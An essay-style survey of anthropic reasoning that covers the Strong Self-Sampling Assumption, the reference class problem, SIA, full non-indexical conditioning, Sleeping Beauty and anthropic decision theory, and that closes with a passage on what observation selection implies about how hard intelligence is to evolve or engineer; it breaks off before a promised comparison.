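# The Strong Self-Sampling Assumption, Its Critics and Its Rivals in Reasoning about AI

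## The Strong Self-Sampling Assumption and the reference class problem

Anthropic reasoning is the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist, and from where and when they exist. Cosmologists, astrobiologists and philosophers use it on questions for which there is little ordinary data, such as how common life is in the universe and how long humanity will last. One of its rules, the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), says that you should treat your current experience as a random draw from a larger collection of experiences, and adjust your beliefs about the world to fit. The reference class problem is that nobody has settled which experiences belong in the collection, and different choices lead to very different beliefs.

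### Why your own position counts as evidence

A fisherman whose net lets through everything under six inches learns nothing about small fish from a catch of a hundred large ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) uses this example in *Anthropic Bias* to introduce observation selection effects, the distortions that arise because every observation needs an observer in the right place to make it. Intelligent life evolved on Earth, but this doesn't show that it evolves easily, because people will find themselves only on planets where it did evolve, however rare those planets are. The observation fits the theory that intelligent life is rare as well as it fits the theory that it is common, provided that intelligent life arises somewhere on both theories.

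In a very large universe, the same reasoning would undermine all evidence. Every possible observation occurs somewhere, including the mistaken ones made by "freak observers", such as people whose instruments failed in some wildly unlikely way or brains that formed by chance out of a cloud of gas. "Somebody measured this value" would be true whatever the real value is, so no measurement could favour one theory over another. To let measurements count as evidence again, Bostrom adds the fact that *you* made the measurement, and the expectation that you are not one of the rare freaks. That fact is indexical information, which is about who, where or when you are rather than what the world contains.

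The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is a rule for using such information. You reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as drawn. *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, the fourth chapter of the book, begins with an easy case. A hundred prisoners each have their own cell, and ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. The prisoners know this but cannot see the colour of their own cell. Under SSA, each should be 90% confident of being in a blue one. The chapter supports that figure with a betting argument. If all the prisoners have the same credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability), an outsider can devise bets that are sure to take money from them as a group unless that credence is 90%. The prisoners' ignorance of their own cell's colour is enough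 to justify the figure, even if nobody assigned the cells by lottery.

The reference class can be broad. In an example by the philosopher John Leslie, three people receive an emerald in one century and five thousand receive one several centuries later. If you hold an emerald and do not know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one. This reasoning treats you as a sample from a class of people who do not all live at the same time. Leslie also imagines a plan to rear three people of one sex and five thousand of the other. A woman who learns that she is part of the plan can reasonably conclude that the larger group was female. Her inference works only if her reference class includes men, even though she knows she is not one.

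### God's Coin Toss

In all these cases the number of people is the same whichever hypothesis is true. The problem is harder when the number depends on the hypothesis. The physicist Ken Olum gives a clean version of the standard example in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000). God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. On tails he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows the arrangement, and nobody can see into the other rooms. You look at your door and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How confident should you be that the coin fell heads?

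Suppose first that your reference class is everyone God created. Before you look, heads and tails each have probability 1/2. On heads you were certain to find a number from 1 to 10. On tails your chance was 10 in 1,000, or 1/100. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{heads}\mid\text{rooms 1 to 10})=\frac{\tfrac12\times 1}{\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac1{100}}=\frac{100}{101}$$

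or about 99%.

Now suppose that the coin, the rooms and what you saw stay the same, but your reference class contains only people who know that they are in rooms 1 to 10. Every member of that class is in those rooms whether the coin lands heads or tails, so your door number does not favour either outcome and your credence stays at 1/2.

Olum makes the difficulty worse by putting chimpanzees in the last 990 rooms, so that there are ten humans on heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. Heads is again nearly certain if chimpanzees belong to your reference class, but has probability 1/2 if they don't, perhaps because they cannot follow a philosophical argument. You would therefore have to know something about the intellect of chimpanzees to work out how the coin landed, even though you can already see that you are not a chimpanzee.

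### From observers to observer-moments

*Observation Selection Theory*, chapter 10 of *Anthropic Bias*, replaces the observer with the observer-moment, a brief stretch of one observer's experience. The SSSA applies SSA to observer-moments, so one should reason as though one's present observer-moment were a random draw from those in its reference class.

One reason for the change is that people can be unsure *when* they are as well as who they are. Mr Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists, spends two hours in Room 1 and then one hour in Room 2, and he cannot retain memories. SSA doesn't help him work out which room he is in, because the same observer occupies both. If he counts observer-moments, he should be 2/3 confident that he is in Room 1. The length of a moment doesn't matter as long as all moments are equally long, since five seconds and five minutes both give a ratio of two to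 one. Bostrom suggests measuring the length by how much thought and experience takes place. On that measure, a mind running as software has more observer-moments per second on a fast computer than on a slow one.

The other reason is that SSA with a broad class has consequences that most people find hard to accept. In an example from Olum, astronomers learn that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and doing great damage on Earth, though not enough to kill everyone. Humanity makes a firm plan to colonise space if the star explodes, which would multiply the number of people who ever live by a thousand. Under SSA, the people who made the plan should then put the chance of an explosion below 1%, because an explosion would make them extremely early members of their class. Bostrom denies that such cases give anyone a reason to believe in paranormal powers, but he still wants a way to avoid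 the predictions.

Observer-moments offer one, because different moments in the same person's life can have different reference classes. Bostrom makes this point with a smaller experiment, but it also applies to God's Coin Toss. Suppose we split each person's time into a moment before looking at the door and a moment after. All the "before" moments go in one class, and the moments of people who know they are in rooms 1 to 10 go in another. If you are in one of those rooms, your credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after you look.

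One obvious objection is that, before looking, you could already work out that a low number on the door would make heads 100 times as likely as tails, so you should adopt that credence when you see a low number. Bostrom replies that when you look, you lose a fact as well as gain one. You can no longer say "this is a moment before I have looked", and "this moment" now refers to a different moment. The usual rule of updating assumes that one new fact is the only relevant change, so it does not require you to adopt the credence you had prepared. Bostrom argues only that you may depart from it, not that you must. Anyone who accepts the strange predictions may keep every observer-moment in a single reference class.

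### The Observation Equation

The theory takes the form of an equation into which any choice of class can go:

$$P_\alpha(h\mid e)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{\sigma\,\in\,\Omega_h\cap\,\Omega_e}\frac{P_\alpha(w_\sigma)}{|\Omega_\sigma\cap\Omega(w_\sigma)|}$$

- $\alpha$ is the observer-moment doing the reasoning, $h$ is a hypothesis and $e$ is the evidence.
- $\Omega_e$ is the set of possible observer-moments for which $e$ is true, and $\Omega_h$ the set for which $h$ is true. The sum runs over every moment $\sigma$ in both sets.
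- $w_\sigma$ is the possible world that contains $\sigma$, and $P_\alpha(w_\sigma)$ is its prior probability, before the evidence.
- $\Omega_\sigma$ is the reference class of $\sigma$, and $\Omega(w_\sigma)$ is the set of all observer-moments in its world. The denominator is therefore the number of class members that exist in that world.
- $\gamma$ is the same sum over the whole of $\Omega_e$. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

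Suppose each person in God's Coin Toss has one observer-moment, just after looking. Ten moments then have your evidence if the coin lands heads, and ten if it lands tails. If the reference class includes everyone, each of these moments contributes 1/2 ÷ 10 on heads and 1/2 ÷ 1,000 on tails. The totals are 1/2 for heads and 1/200 for tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. If the reference class includes only the people in rooms 1 to 10, each moment contributes 1/2 ÷ 10 on either outcome, so the totals are equal and the probability of heads is 1/2.

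Bostrom rejects the narrowest possible reference class, which contains only moments you cannot tell apart from your own, because it makes evidence too weak. If a world contains $n$ moments with exactly your evidence, and those moments are the whole class, then in the equation the world contributes $n$ times its prior divided by $n$, which is just its prior. Evidence can then rule out only worlds in which nobody has it, so it cannot rule out any world large enough for freak observers to have it.

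A smaller case in *Observation Selection Theory* shows the same failure. On one theory, two rooms hold people with black beards and a third holds someone with a white beard. On a rival theory, the numbers are reversed. Finding that you have a black beard should favour the first theory. Its probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if the reference class includes all three people, but stays at 1/2 with the narrowest class.

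So the reference class must include more than the observer-moments you cannot distinguish from your own, and anyone who rejects the strange predictions must also leave some observer-moments out. Bostrom suspects that the choice between those limits will always be partly subjective, like the choice of a prior, on which reasonable people can also differ.

### Objections to the class

The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, rejects the comparison between choosing a reference class and choosing a prior. A prior expresses a belief about the world. A decision to count chimpanzees in your class doesn't. Neal thinks it reflects an ethical judgement, if anything, so it should have no effect on what you believe about coins or human extinction. The reference class does resemble a prior in that the factor of 100 between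 the two answers in God's Coin Toss works like prior odds, and enough ordinary evidence about the coin would outweigh it. But people with different priors disagree about something, whereas people with different reference classes can agree that the coin is fair, that God did as he said, and what is written on the door, and still be 99% confident of heads in one case and 50% in the other.

Putting everything into the reference class does not solve the problem either, because we still have to define an observer. In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Brian Tomasik asks whether the term covers a short computer program that prints one of its own variables, or two mirrors facing each other. He thinks there is no sharp line between observers and everything else.

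The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects to the way Bostrom lets the reference class change. He argues that the only justification for the change is that it gives the answers Bostrom wanted in a few awkward cases, and that a theory this flexible can give almost any answer. He also argues that the change does not work. Suppose that God tosses a coin and creates a million people whichever way it lands. On heads they all get red jackets, and on tails one gets a red jacket and the rest get blue. If you see that your jacket is red, you should be almost certain of heads. Bostrom needs that verdict because the case has the same structure as trusting a measurement in a universe with freak observers. But if your reference class is "people who know that their jacket is red", the kind of class that kept your credence at 1/2 in God's Coin Toss, your credence stays at 1/2 here too. To get both answers, Bostrom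 would have to use a narrow class in one case and a wide one in the other, although your own situation is the same in both.

A defender of narrow classes could accept the 1/2. *Is God's coin toss with equal numbers a counterexample to mrcSSA?*, an online post about this case, explains the reasoning: the only evidence is that *someone* has a red jacket, which was certain whether the coin landed heads or tails. This position is consistent, but it gives up the indexical fact that SSA was supposed to use, and the problem of freak observers returns. Carlsmith's second argument is more damaging than the first because it uses only judgements that Bostrom shares.

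The astronomer Brian Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, objects to the sampling itself. Under SSA, each additional observer in the class whom you can tell apart from yourself lowers a theory's probability. The theory with the fewest observers is solipsism, which holds that you are the only conscious being and everyone else is an illusion. Suppose you give it a prior of one in a billion. About a hundred billion humans have been born, so if they were all conscious, your chance of being you was about one in a hundred billion. If solipsism is true, that chance was 1. Multiplying the priors by these chances makes solipsism about 100 times as probable as its denial.

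Counting observer-moments instead of observers makes the bias toward solipsism far stronger. Lacki assumes that each observation takes 100 seconds and that an average life lasts ten years, which gives each person about three million moments. The most extreme solipsism, on which only your present moment exists, is then favored by a factor of about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Narrowing the reference class to humans, or to people alive today, does not remove the effect. It disappears only when the class shrinks to something like yourself at this instant, and such a class is almost useless for weighing evidence.

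Lacki answers that the calculation assumes a lone mind was certain to have your experiences, when it could have imagined many other lives. Once solipsism is divided into a separate hypothesis for each imagined life, the one that matches yours has a much smaller prior, and solipsism's advantage can disappear. The objection therefore counts against SSA as people usually apply it, with coarse hypotheses and a simple count of observers.

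### Full indexical conditioning

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep the sampling step and argue that the reference class problem is only apparent. Their rule is full indexical conditioning (FIC). It starts from a reasoner, Alice, with all her memories, and multiplies two probabilities:

$$P(\text{Alice exists})\times P(\text{Alice is the one selected}\mid\text{Alice exists})$$

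Neal's own rule, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), has only the existence term, because it uses only the fact that someone with your memories exists. The selection term comes from SSA. It requires only that you cannot predict which of the existing observers is doing the reasoning, not that there was a real lottery.

Suppose that Alice was born in Wales and has never learned the population of Wales or of the USA. Each Welsh person has the same tiny chance $\epsilon$ of having exactly her memories, so the existence term is $N_{\text{Wales}}\,\epsilon$. If the class is the people of both countries, the selection term is $1/(N_{\text{Wales}}+N_{\text{USA}})$. The product is proportional to

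$$\frac{N_{\text{Wales}}}{N_{\text{Wales}}+N_{\text{USA}}}$$

which is the Welsh share of the two populations. If Alice began by treating every share as equally likely, her probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

Enlarging the class to the whole of the United Kingdom and North America changes the denominator. Brewer and colleagues point out that the new expression is the Welsh share of the UK multiplied by the UK's share of the total. Alice's evidence favours high values of both, just as it favoured a high Welsh share before. In their view, choosing a class means choosing how to factor one proportion into others, and this does not change substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. If Alice wants to know what share of the UK is Welsh, her class must include at least the whole UK. If it contains only herself, the denominator disappears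 and FIC becomes FNC.

The rule also applies to consciousness. Brewer and colleagues say that questions about life in the universe do not require a view on whether dogs, ants or large language models are conscious. When the question is which beings are conscious, however, they accept that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of conscious beings, and that solipsism has the highest likelihood of all. The evidence is weak against moderate alternatives but strong against a theory on which humans are one in a million conscious beings, because the likelihood is proportional to the human share.

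To test the claim about large classes, suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 20 trillion, with equal prior probability. Alice knows how many humans came before her, so only one place in human history could be hers. The existence term is therefore the same on both hypotheses, and only the selection term can change their relative probabilities. If her reference class is all humans, the selection term is 1/N(humans), which favours the smaller total 100 to 1 and raises its probability to 99%. The Doomsday argument uses the same reasoning to infer from our early place in history that humanity will probably end soon.

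Now suppose her class is all minds, and there are 1,980 trillion non-human minds whatever happens to humanity. The selection term is 1/N(all minds). The total number of minds is 1,980.2 trillion on one hypothesis and 2,000 trillion on the other. These totals are almost the same, so the probability of the smaller human total is 50.2%. Both classes contain every human, so both are large enough for a question about humans, but they give different forecasts from the same priors.

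The forecasts do agree if Alice also expects the human share of all minds to be the same however many humans there are, say 99 other minds for every human. One over the number of all minds equals one over the number of humans, multiplied by the human share. When the expected share is constant, this extra factor cancels and the larger class also gives 99%. If the number of other minds is independent of the number of humans, the expected share grows with the human total and offsets the penalty on larger totals. The appendix by Brewer and colleagues includes this factor in general form and again in an example of *Homo sapiens* within the genus *Homo*. There they call it irrelevant to an estimate of the size of the genus, but relevant when the number of *Homo sapiens* is of interest, as it is in a forecast about humanity.

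## Three rival rules: SIA, full non-indexical conditioning and anthropic decision theory

Under FIC, changing the reference class can change a forecast because the size of the class appears in the denominator. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) avoids this by introducing a factor that cancels the class size. Under SIA, you multiply your ordinary prior for each possible world by the number of observers in that world who have your evidence, then rescale the results to add up to 1. In God's Coin Toss, if you know that you are in one of the first ten rooms, ten people have that evidence whichever way the coin lands, so your credence in heads is 1/2 whether the other rooms hold humans or chimpanzees.

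### How the reference class cancels

Neal derives this in a few lines. Let A and B be hypotheses with equal priors. If A is true, the reference class has $|C|_A$ members, and $|D|_A$ of them have your data. SSA treats you as a random member of the class, so on A your data have probability $|D|_A/|C|_A$. Now suppose that your existence also counts as evidence for a larger population, so that you multiply the prior of A by $|C|_A$. Doing the same for B gives

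$$P(A\mid D)=\frac{|C|_A\cdot\frac{|D|_A}{|C|_A}}{|C|_A\cdot\frac{|D|_A}{|C|_A}+|C|_B\cdot\frac{|D|_B}{|C|_B}}=\frac{|D|_A}{|D|_A+|D|_B}$$

Any other reference class gives the same answer, as long as it includes everyone who could have had your data. Bostrom used the name SIA for the population weighting alone. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong notes that most people now use the name for the weighting and the sampling combined.

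SIA favours theories with more observers who have your evidence, not theories with more observers of any kind. Earth has about 10<sup>21</sup> times as many bacteria as humans, so a theory on which bacteria are intelligent adds an enormous number of observers. None of them has your evidence, so SIA leaves the theory's odds unchanged. SSA, with all intelligent beings in the reference class, divides the odds by about 10<sup>21</sup>.

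In an online post, Armstrong argues that if you have no exact duplicates, SIA is just the update an outsider would make on learning that you exist. But the outsider's update depends on how they learn it. An outsider who asks whether a person of exactly your description exists, and is told "yes", will update as SIA requires, while one who picks an existing person at random and finds that it is you will update as SSA requires. The comparison therefore restates the disagreement between the two rules without settling it.

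### Sleeping Beauty

The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that erases her memory of Monday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

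SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class is her own awakenings, because she was certain to wake up with this evidence whichever way the coin landed. SIA gives 1/3, because tails produces two such awakenings and heads produces one.

The answer of 1/2 creates a problem if she then learns that it is Monday. Given heads, it was certain to be Monday, and given tails, the probability was 1/2, so her credence in heads should rise to 2/3. But the experimenters could wait to toss the coin until Monday night, and she would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. If she starts at 1/3 instead, the same update brings her to 1/2.

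Neal also argues for 1/3 by adding a prince who sleeps in the same room as Beauty. The experimenters wake him on both days however the coin lands, and give him the same drug in between. If he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should assign heads a probability of 1/3, since the chance of finding her awake was 1/2 if the coin landed heads and 1 if it landed tails. Beauty can talk to him and has the same information, so she has no reason to disagree. There seems to be no reason for her answer to change if he leaves the room.

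Another of his cases involves no drug. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two. On tails, he has a child with each of two women in different ports. On heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he has not read. You are his child, and you don't know whether you have a half-sibling. Your mother had a 1/2 chance of being chosen on heads and was certain to have a child on tails, so the probability that you are an only child is 1/3.

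SSA can give Beauty almost the same figure if the reference class is large enough. If she and the prince both count all of her awakenings and his, they both get 2/5. If they count everyone's awakenings, they both get very nearly 1/3. To get 1/2, Beauty has to leave the prince out of her class, and then the two disagree.

Bets seem to support 1/3 as well. Suppose that at each awakening Beauty chooses Left, which pays $3 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays $2 if it landed tails. With a credence of 1/2 she expects $1.50 from Left and $1 from Right, so she chooses Left. But always choosing Left would earn her an average of $1.50 per experiment, while always choosing Right would earn her $2, because Right pays twice on tails. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2015) proved that people who reason as SIA requires always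 maximise their expected payout in games where each choice adds its own separate amount to the total. The proof assumes causal decision theory, which tells you to consider only what your present choice will cause.

Conitzer warns against reading too much into this, because in other games Beauty earns more with a plainly wrong credence. In one, she always wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time, and a coin with a 99% chance of heads determines the payoffs. On heads she gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. On tails she gets $100 for each press of Left. Beauty assumes that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If the coin landed heads, pressing Right today then gains her $100 whichever button that is, so she presses Right every time and usually ends up with $100.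 If she had believed that tails was 99% likely, she would have pressed Left every time and usually ended up with $200.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher. Two cosmological theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies that the universe contains about ten intelligent species and the other about ten trillion. Physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA makes the larger number a trillion times as probable. If the experiment favored the smaller number, the philosopher would attribute the result to error or fraud, since the chance of either is much greater than one in a trillion.

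Neal thinks it matters why the theories disagree. They may agree on the size of the universe and differ only about how common life is in it. Suppose one theory says that planets like Earth can form around only one star in a hundred, and the other says they can form around any star. Suppose also that beings live in the atmosphere of every star, and those in our Sun discover people on Earth. They would take this as ordinary evidence favoring the second theory by a factor of 100. SIA tells us to favor it by the same factor, so in this case it only makes us agree with an outside observer.

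No bystander can help when the theories disagree about the size of the universe. Neal accepts that odds of a trillion to one look unreasonable in this case. But he doubts that anyone has a sound basis for a prior about the universe's size, so he sees no clear grounds for rejecting SIA.

Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, dislikes the philosopher's conclusion but thinks we should consider accepting it, because it follows from the reasoning that gives 1/3 for Sleeping Beauty. If the experimenters woke Beauty on both days however the coin landed, she would give each combination of coin and day a probability of 1/4. If she then learned that it was not Tuesday after heads, the other three combinations would remain equally likely, and heads would have probability 1/3. The same reasoning works for any number of awakenings. With a trillion awakenings on tails, Beauty would consider tails a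 trillion times as probable as heads and be as confident as the philosopher.

Anyone who accepts the 1/3 answer in Sleeping Beauty but rejects the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion has to find a difference between the cases. One possible difference is that a fair coin has a known frequency of heads, while the prior for a cosmological theory is a judgement. That is a good reason to distrust the prior, but SIA multiplies whatever prior you give it, and a factor of a trillion is enough to outweigh most priors. The online essay *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* goes further than Carlsmith and defends SIA even if a workable alternative existed.

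### Full non-indexical conditioning

Neal's FNC needs no reference class, because it uses only the fact that someone with your memories exists. You must include *all* your memories, even those that look irrelevant. Suppose experimenters recruit between 1 and 20 people, with every number equally likely, and each person tosses a coin three times in a separate room. You are one of them, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you update only on the fact that somebody got this sequence, 20 subjects become about seven times as probable as one. If you also include your hair colour, your school and everything else you remember, each subject has some tiny chance $\epsilon$ of matching you in every respect, so the chance that one of $n$ subjects does is almost exactly $n\epsilon$. Twenty subjects are then 20 times as probable as one, which is also SIA's answer.

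SIA and full non-indexical conditioning agree whenever the chance that anyone has your memories is small, because that chance then grows in proportion to the number of people who might have had them. Both rules therefore give heads a probability of 1/3 in the Sleeping Beauty problem, since her exact experience on waking, down to her heart rate and the movements of a fly on the wall, has two chances to occur on tails and one on heads.

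SIA and FNC stop agreeing in a universe large enough to contain exact duplicates of you. Once it is nearly certain that someone has your memories, additional observers make no difference under FNC. Neal restricts FNC to smaller universes, but argues that these can still be very large. Even if each of the brain's 10<sup>11</sup> neurons stored a single bit, there would be about 10<sup>30,000,000,000</sup> possible sets of memories, while the observable universe has held perhaps 10<sup>42</sup> observers on generous assumptions. Within that limit, FNC also deals with freak observers, because someone with your memories, including the memory of a particular measurement, is much more likely to exist if the measurement was correct.

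Brewer and colleagues object that FNC draws very strong conclusions from very little. They consider a universe with $N$ sites suitable for life, such as habitable planets. Life arises at each site with probability $\theta$, and conscious observers then arise with probability $\phi$. Alice knows neither probability, so she gives both a log-uniform prior, which makes every factor of ten equally likely. If the range runs from 10<sup>-30</sup> to 1, she starts with a 10% credence that $\theta$ is above 1 in 1,000.

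Under FNC the likelihood of her existence is approximately $N\theta\phi\epsilon$. The prior is proportional to $1/(\theta\phi)$, so the two cancel and leave a uniform distribution between roughly 0 and 1. Alice is therefore 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one suitable site in 1,000, although she has looked at no planets and could have spent her whole life in a cell. FIC would give about 25% with 10<sup>22</sup> sites. Both calculations use the same priors and evidence, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of rule.

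### Credences that move in a known direction

Armstrong's online post *Anthropics* raises a different objection to FNC. Suppose the universe contains either one copy of you or 100, with equal probability. The copies start out identical and never communicate, and each sees its own series of random bits. After $n$ bits, the chance that a single copy has seen exactly your series is $2^{-n}$. With 100 copies, the chance that at least one has seen it is $1-(1-2^{-n})^{100}$. Dividing the second number by the first gives the odds in favour of 100 copies.

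| Bits seen | Odds for 100 copies | Credence in 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2:1 | 67% |
| 5 | 31:1 | 97% |
| 10 | 95:1 | 99% |
| 20 | 100:1 | 99% |

Every series of bits has the same effect, so you know before you see any of them that your odds will climb to about 100:1. Normally, if you are sure that tomorrow's evidence will make you 99% confident of something, you should be 99% confident of it today. If the copies then forget all but one of their bits, the odds fall back to 2:1.

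One commenter replied that this is just the Sleeping Beauty problem, but another pointed out that here nobody loses a memory or gets duplicated before the odds change. Real copies would also have slightly different experiences almost at once, as Neal says of Beauty's two awakenings, so FNC would reach 100:1 within moments. That might help by making the inconsistency brief, but it doesn't explain it.

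SIA gives 100:1 from the beginning, because all 100 copies have your evidence before they see any bits. But Armstrong's *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* describes a similar problem for SIA. Someone tosses a coin and duplicates you immediately if it lands tails, or after one minute if it lands heads. During that minute SIA gives odds of 2:1 for tails, even though you already know it will give 1:1 afterwards.

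SIA has a better defence here than FNC does, because the number of people changes in the case against SIA but stays the same in the case against FNC. One commenter compared the SIA case to a coin toss in which heads means that you die. You give tails a probability of 1/2 beforehand, yet you know that any future self will be certain of tails, and nobody finds this irrational. The commenter also noted that after a duplication you are less sure of being the original, so you have lost information. Armstrong answered that the duplicates remember everything the original knew and can reason from that earlier position.

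The same post objects that SSA lets you change the probability of past events. Suppose a coin toss created one copy of you if it landed heads or 100 if it landed tails, and you know you are the last one made so far. Under SSA, with all the copies in your reference class, the odds are 100:1 for heads. You also have a lever that will create another 9,999 copies, but only if the coin landed heads. If you pull it, you become one of 10,000 on heads, and the odds become 100:1 for tails. A commenter who prefers SSA called this mild, since a credence about the past can reasonably change when you learn what you are about to do. Another observed that the odds don't change if the reference class leaves out the new copies. This avoids the problem, but it relies on the freedom to choose the reference class, which had already made SSA suspect.

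### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool when there may be several copies of the person reasoning. In his alternative, anthropic decision theory (ADT), the reasoner looks for the best decision using only ordinary probabilities, such as 1/2 for a fair coin.

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she can work out the highest price at which she would want her later selves to buy. At a price of £$x$, she loses $x$ once on heads and gains $1-x$ twice on tails. If she is a total altruist, who adds up everyone's gains, the expected value is

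$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-\tfrac32x$$

which is positive for any price below £2/3. If she is a copy-altruistic average utilitarian, who cares about the average gain among her copies, the expected value is

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12(1-x)=\tfrac12-x$$

and she should pay no more than £1/2. These prices match SIA's 2/3 and SSA's 1/2 for tails, although both calculations give the coin the same probability. The difference comes from what she values. Armstrong distinguishes five types of agent:

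| Agent | What it cares about | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | A single cause, such as making paperclips | £2/3 |
| Total altruist | The sum of everyone's wellbeing, or of all its copies' | £2/3 |
| Average altruist | The average wellbeing of its copies | £1/2 |
| Psychologically selfish | Itself, or whichever copy exists if there is only one | £1/2 |
| Physically selfish | Its own body only | £2/3 |

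The two selfish types differ in a version of the problem where heads creates either Beauty or an identical woman, Snow White, and tails creates both. A physically selfish Beauty doesn't mind if Snow White buys a losing coupon. She loses $x$ with probability 1/4 and gains $1-x$ with probability 1/2, so she will pay up to £2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts Snow White's loss as her own when Snow White is the only one who exists, so she will pay only up to £1/2.

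An average altruist who also cares about other people will pay more. With 100 others in the average, her highest price is about 66p, and it approaches £2/3 as the number grows. Widening the reference class has the same effect under SSA, where adding other people's awakenings moved Beauty's credence in heads from 1/2 towards 1/3. Under ADT, the choice of whom to include is openly a matter of values, and Neal suspected the same of the choice of reference class.

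Identical copies can count on deciding alike. To extend the method to agents who are not identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the decisions two agents can jointly reach, and calls it self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. For identical agents, "We will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" is not, because both would act on that belief in the same way. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking.

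Suppose each non-indexical copy of Beauty has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to pay an extra 5p. The copies can still link their decisions at prices below £2/3 or above about 72p. Between those prices they can't, because if both believed their decisions were linked, one who liked the colour would buy and one who didn't would refuse.

ADT treats the Presumptuous Philosopher as a question about bets rather than belief. In Armstrong's version, the smaller universe contains one philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion. If they are total altruists, they should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one in favour of the larger universe, because all of them win if it is the real one. If they are selfish, Armstrong has them bet at even odds. That removes the paradox for psychologically selfish philosophers, but by the reasoning about Snow White, physically selfish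 ones should accept the same extreme odds as the altruists.

The physicists in the story wanted to know how many species there are, and ADT does not give them a credence. We can't infer one from the bets either, because someone who uses SSA and treats their own choice as evidence of what their copies will choose generally bets the same way as someone who uses SIA and causal decision theory. Carlsmith objects to dropping the question of belief, because people with different values can still wonder whether they live in an infinite world.

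ADT is also incomplete as a guide to action. Agents with different interests may prefer different ways of linking their decisions, and then they have to negotiate over who gets most of the benefit. Armstrong leaves that problem unsolved, so he does not present ADT as the ideal decision theory.

### Infinitely many observers

All three rules have difficulty with an infinite universe. If such a universe would contain infinitely many people with your evidence, SIA makes you certain that you live in one, but it doesn't determine which one is more likely. In an example from Carlsmith, God tosses a coin and presses a button once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Each press creates infinitely many copies of you. The number of copies is infinite either way, so multiplying the probabilities of heads and tails by it gives no answer.

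FNC favours an infinite universe over a small one very strongly, but not infinitely, because the probability that someone has your memories cannot exceed 1. In an infinite universe that probability is 1 whatever else is true, so no observation is evidence for or against any hypothesis, and the problem of freak observers returns. Neal proposes to ignore infinity for now. He doubts that the difference between an unimaginably large universe and an infinite one could matter to questions about our own surroundings.

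Armstrong argues that ADT still works if the agents' utilities are bounded or if they have only finitely many options. Bounded utilities seem to be enough, but having finitely many options doesn't, at least for a total altruist. Buying the coupon and refusing it could both affect infinitely many people and leave an infinite total.

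## What the rules imply about how hard intelligence is to produce

An old argument for the feasibility of artificial intelligence holds that since natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had mastered long before people did. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the argument assumes intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. Our own existence doesn't show this, because of observation selection. Every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, even if this happens on only one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

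In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it on Earth, because people could exist without it. So the sonar of bats is good evidence that sonar is not extremely hard to evolve. Our own intelligence is not the same kind of evidence, because people could not exist without it.

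The difference matters to anyone who hopes to copy evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of nervous system evolution within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup>. Engineers could reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, though Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the reduction would be 5 orders of magnitude or 25. But the estimate covers a single planet. If evolution produces intelligence on one planet in a million, a programmer might have to repeat the simulation a million times.

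In a looser form of the argument, evolution's success shows only that producing intelligence is not too difficult, and engineers do it in their own way. This version needs separate evidence that engineers are good at such problems, and it still assumes that intelligence was not very hard to evolve.

### One comparison under each rule

Suppose there are a million planets, and intelligence arises either on one in ten of them (the easy case) or on one in a million (the hard case). At first, you think the two cases are equally likely. All civilisations are the same size, and each is equally likely to contain someone with your evidence. Neal and Armstrong did not discuss this example, so the FNC and ADT rows below are new applications of their rules.

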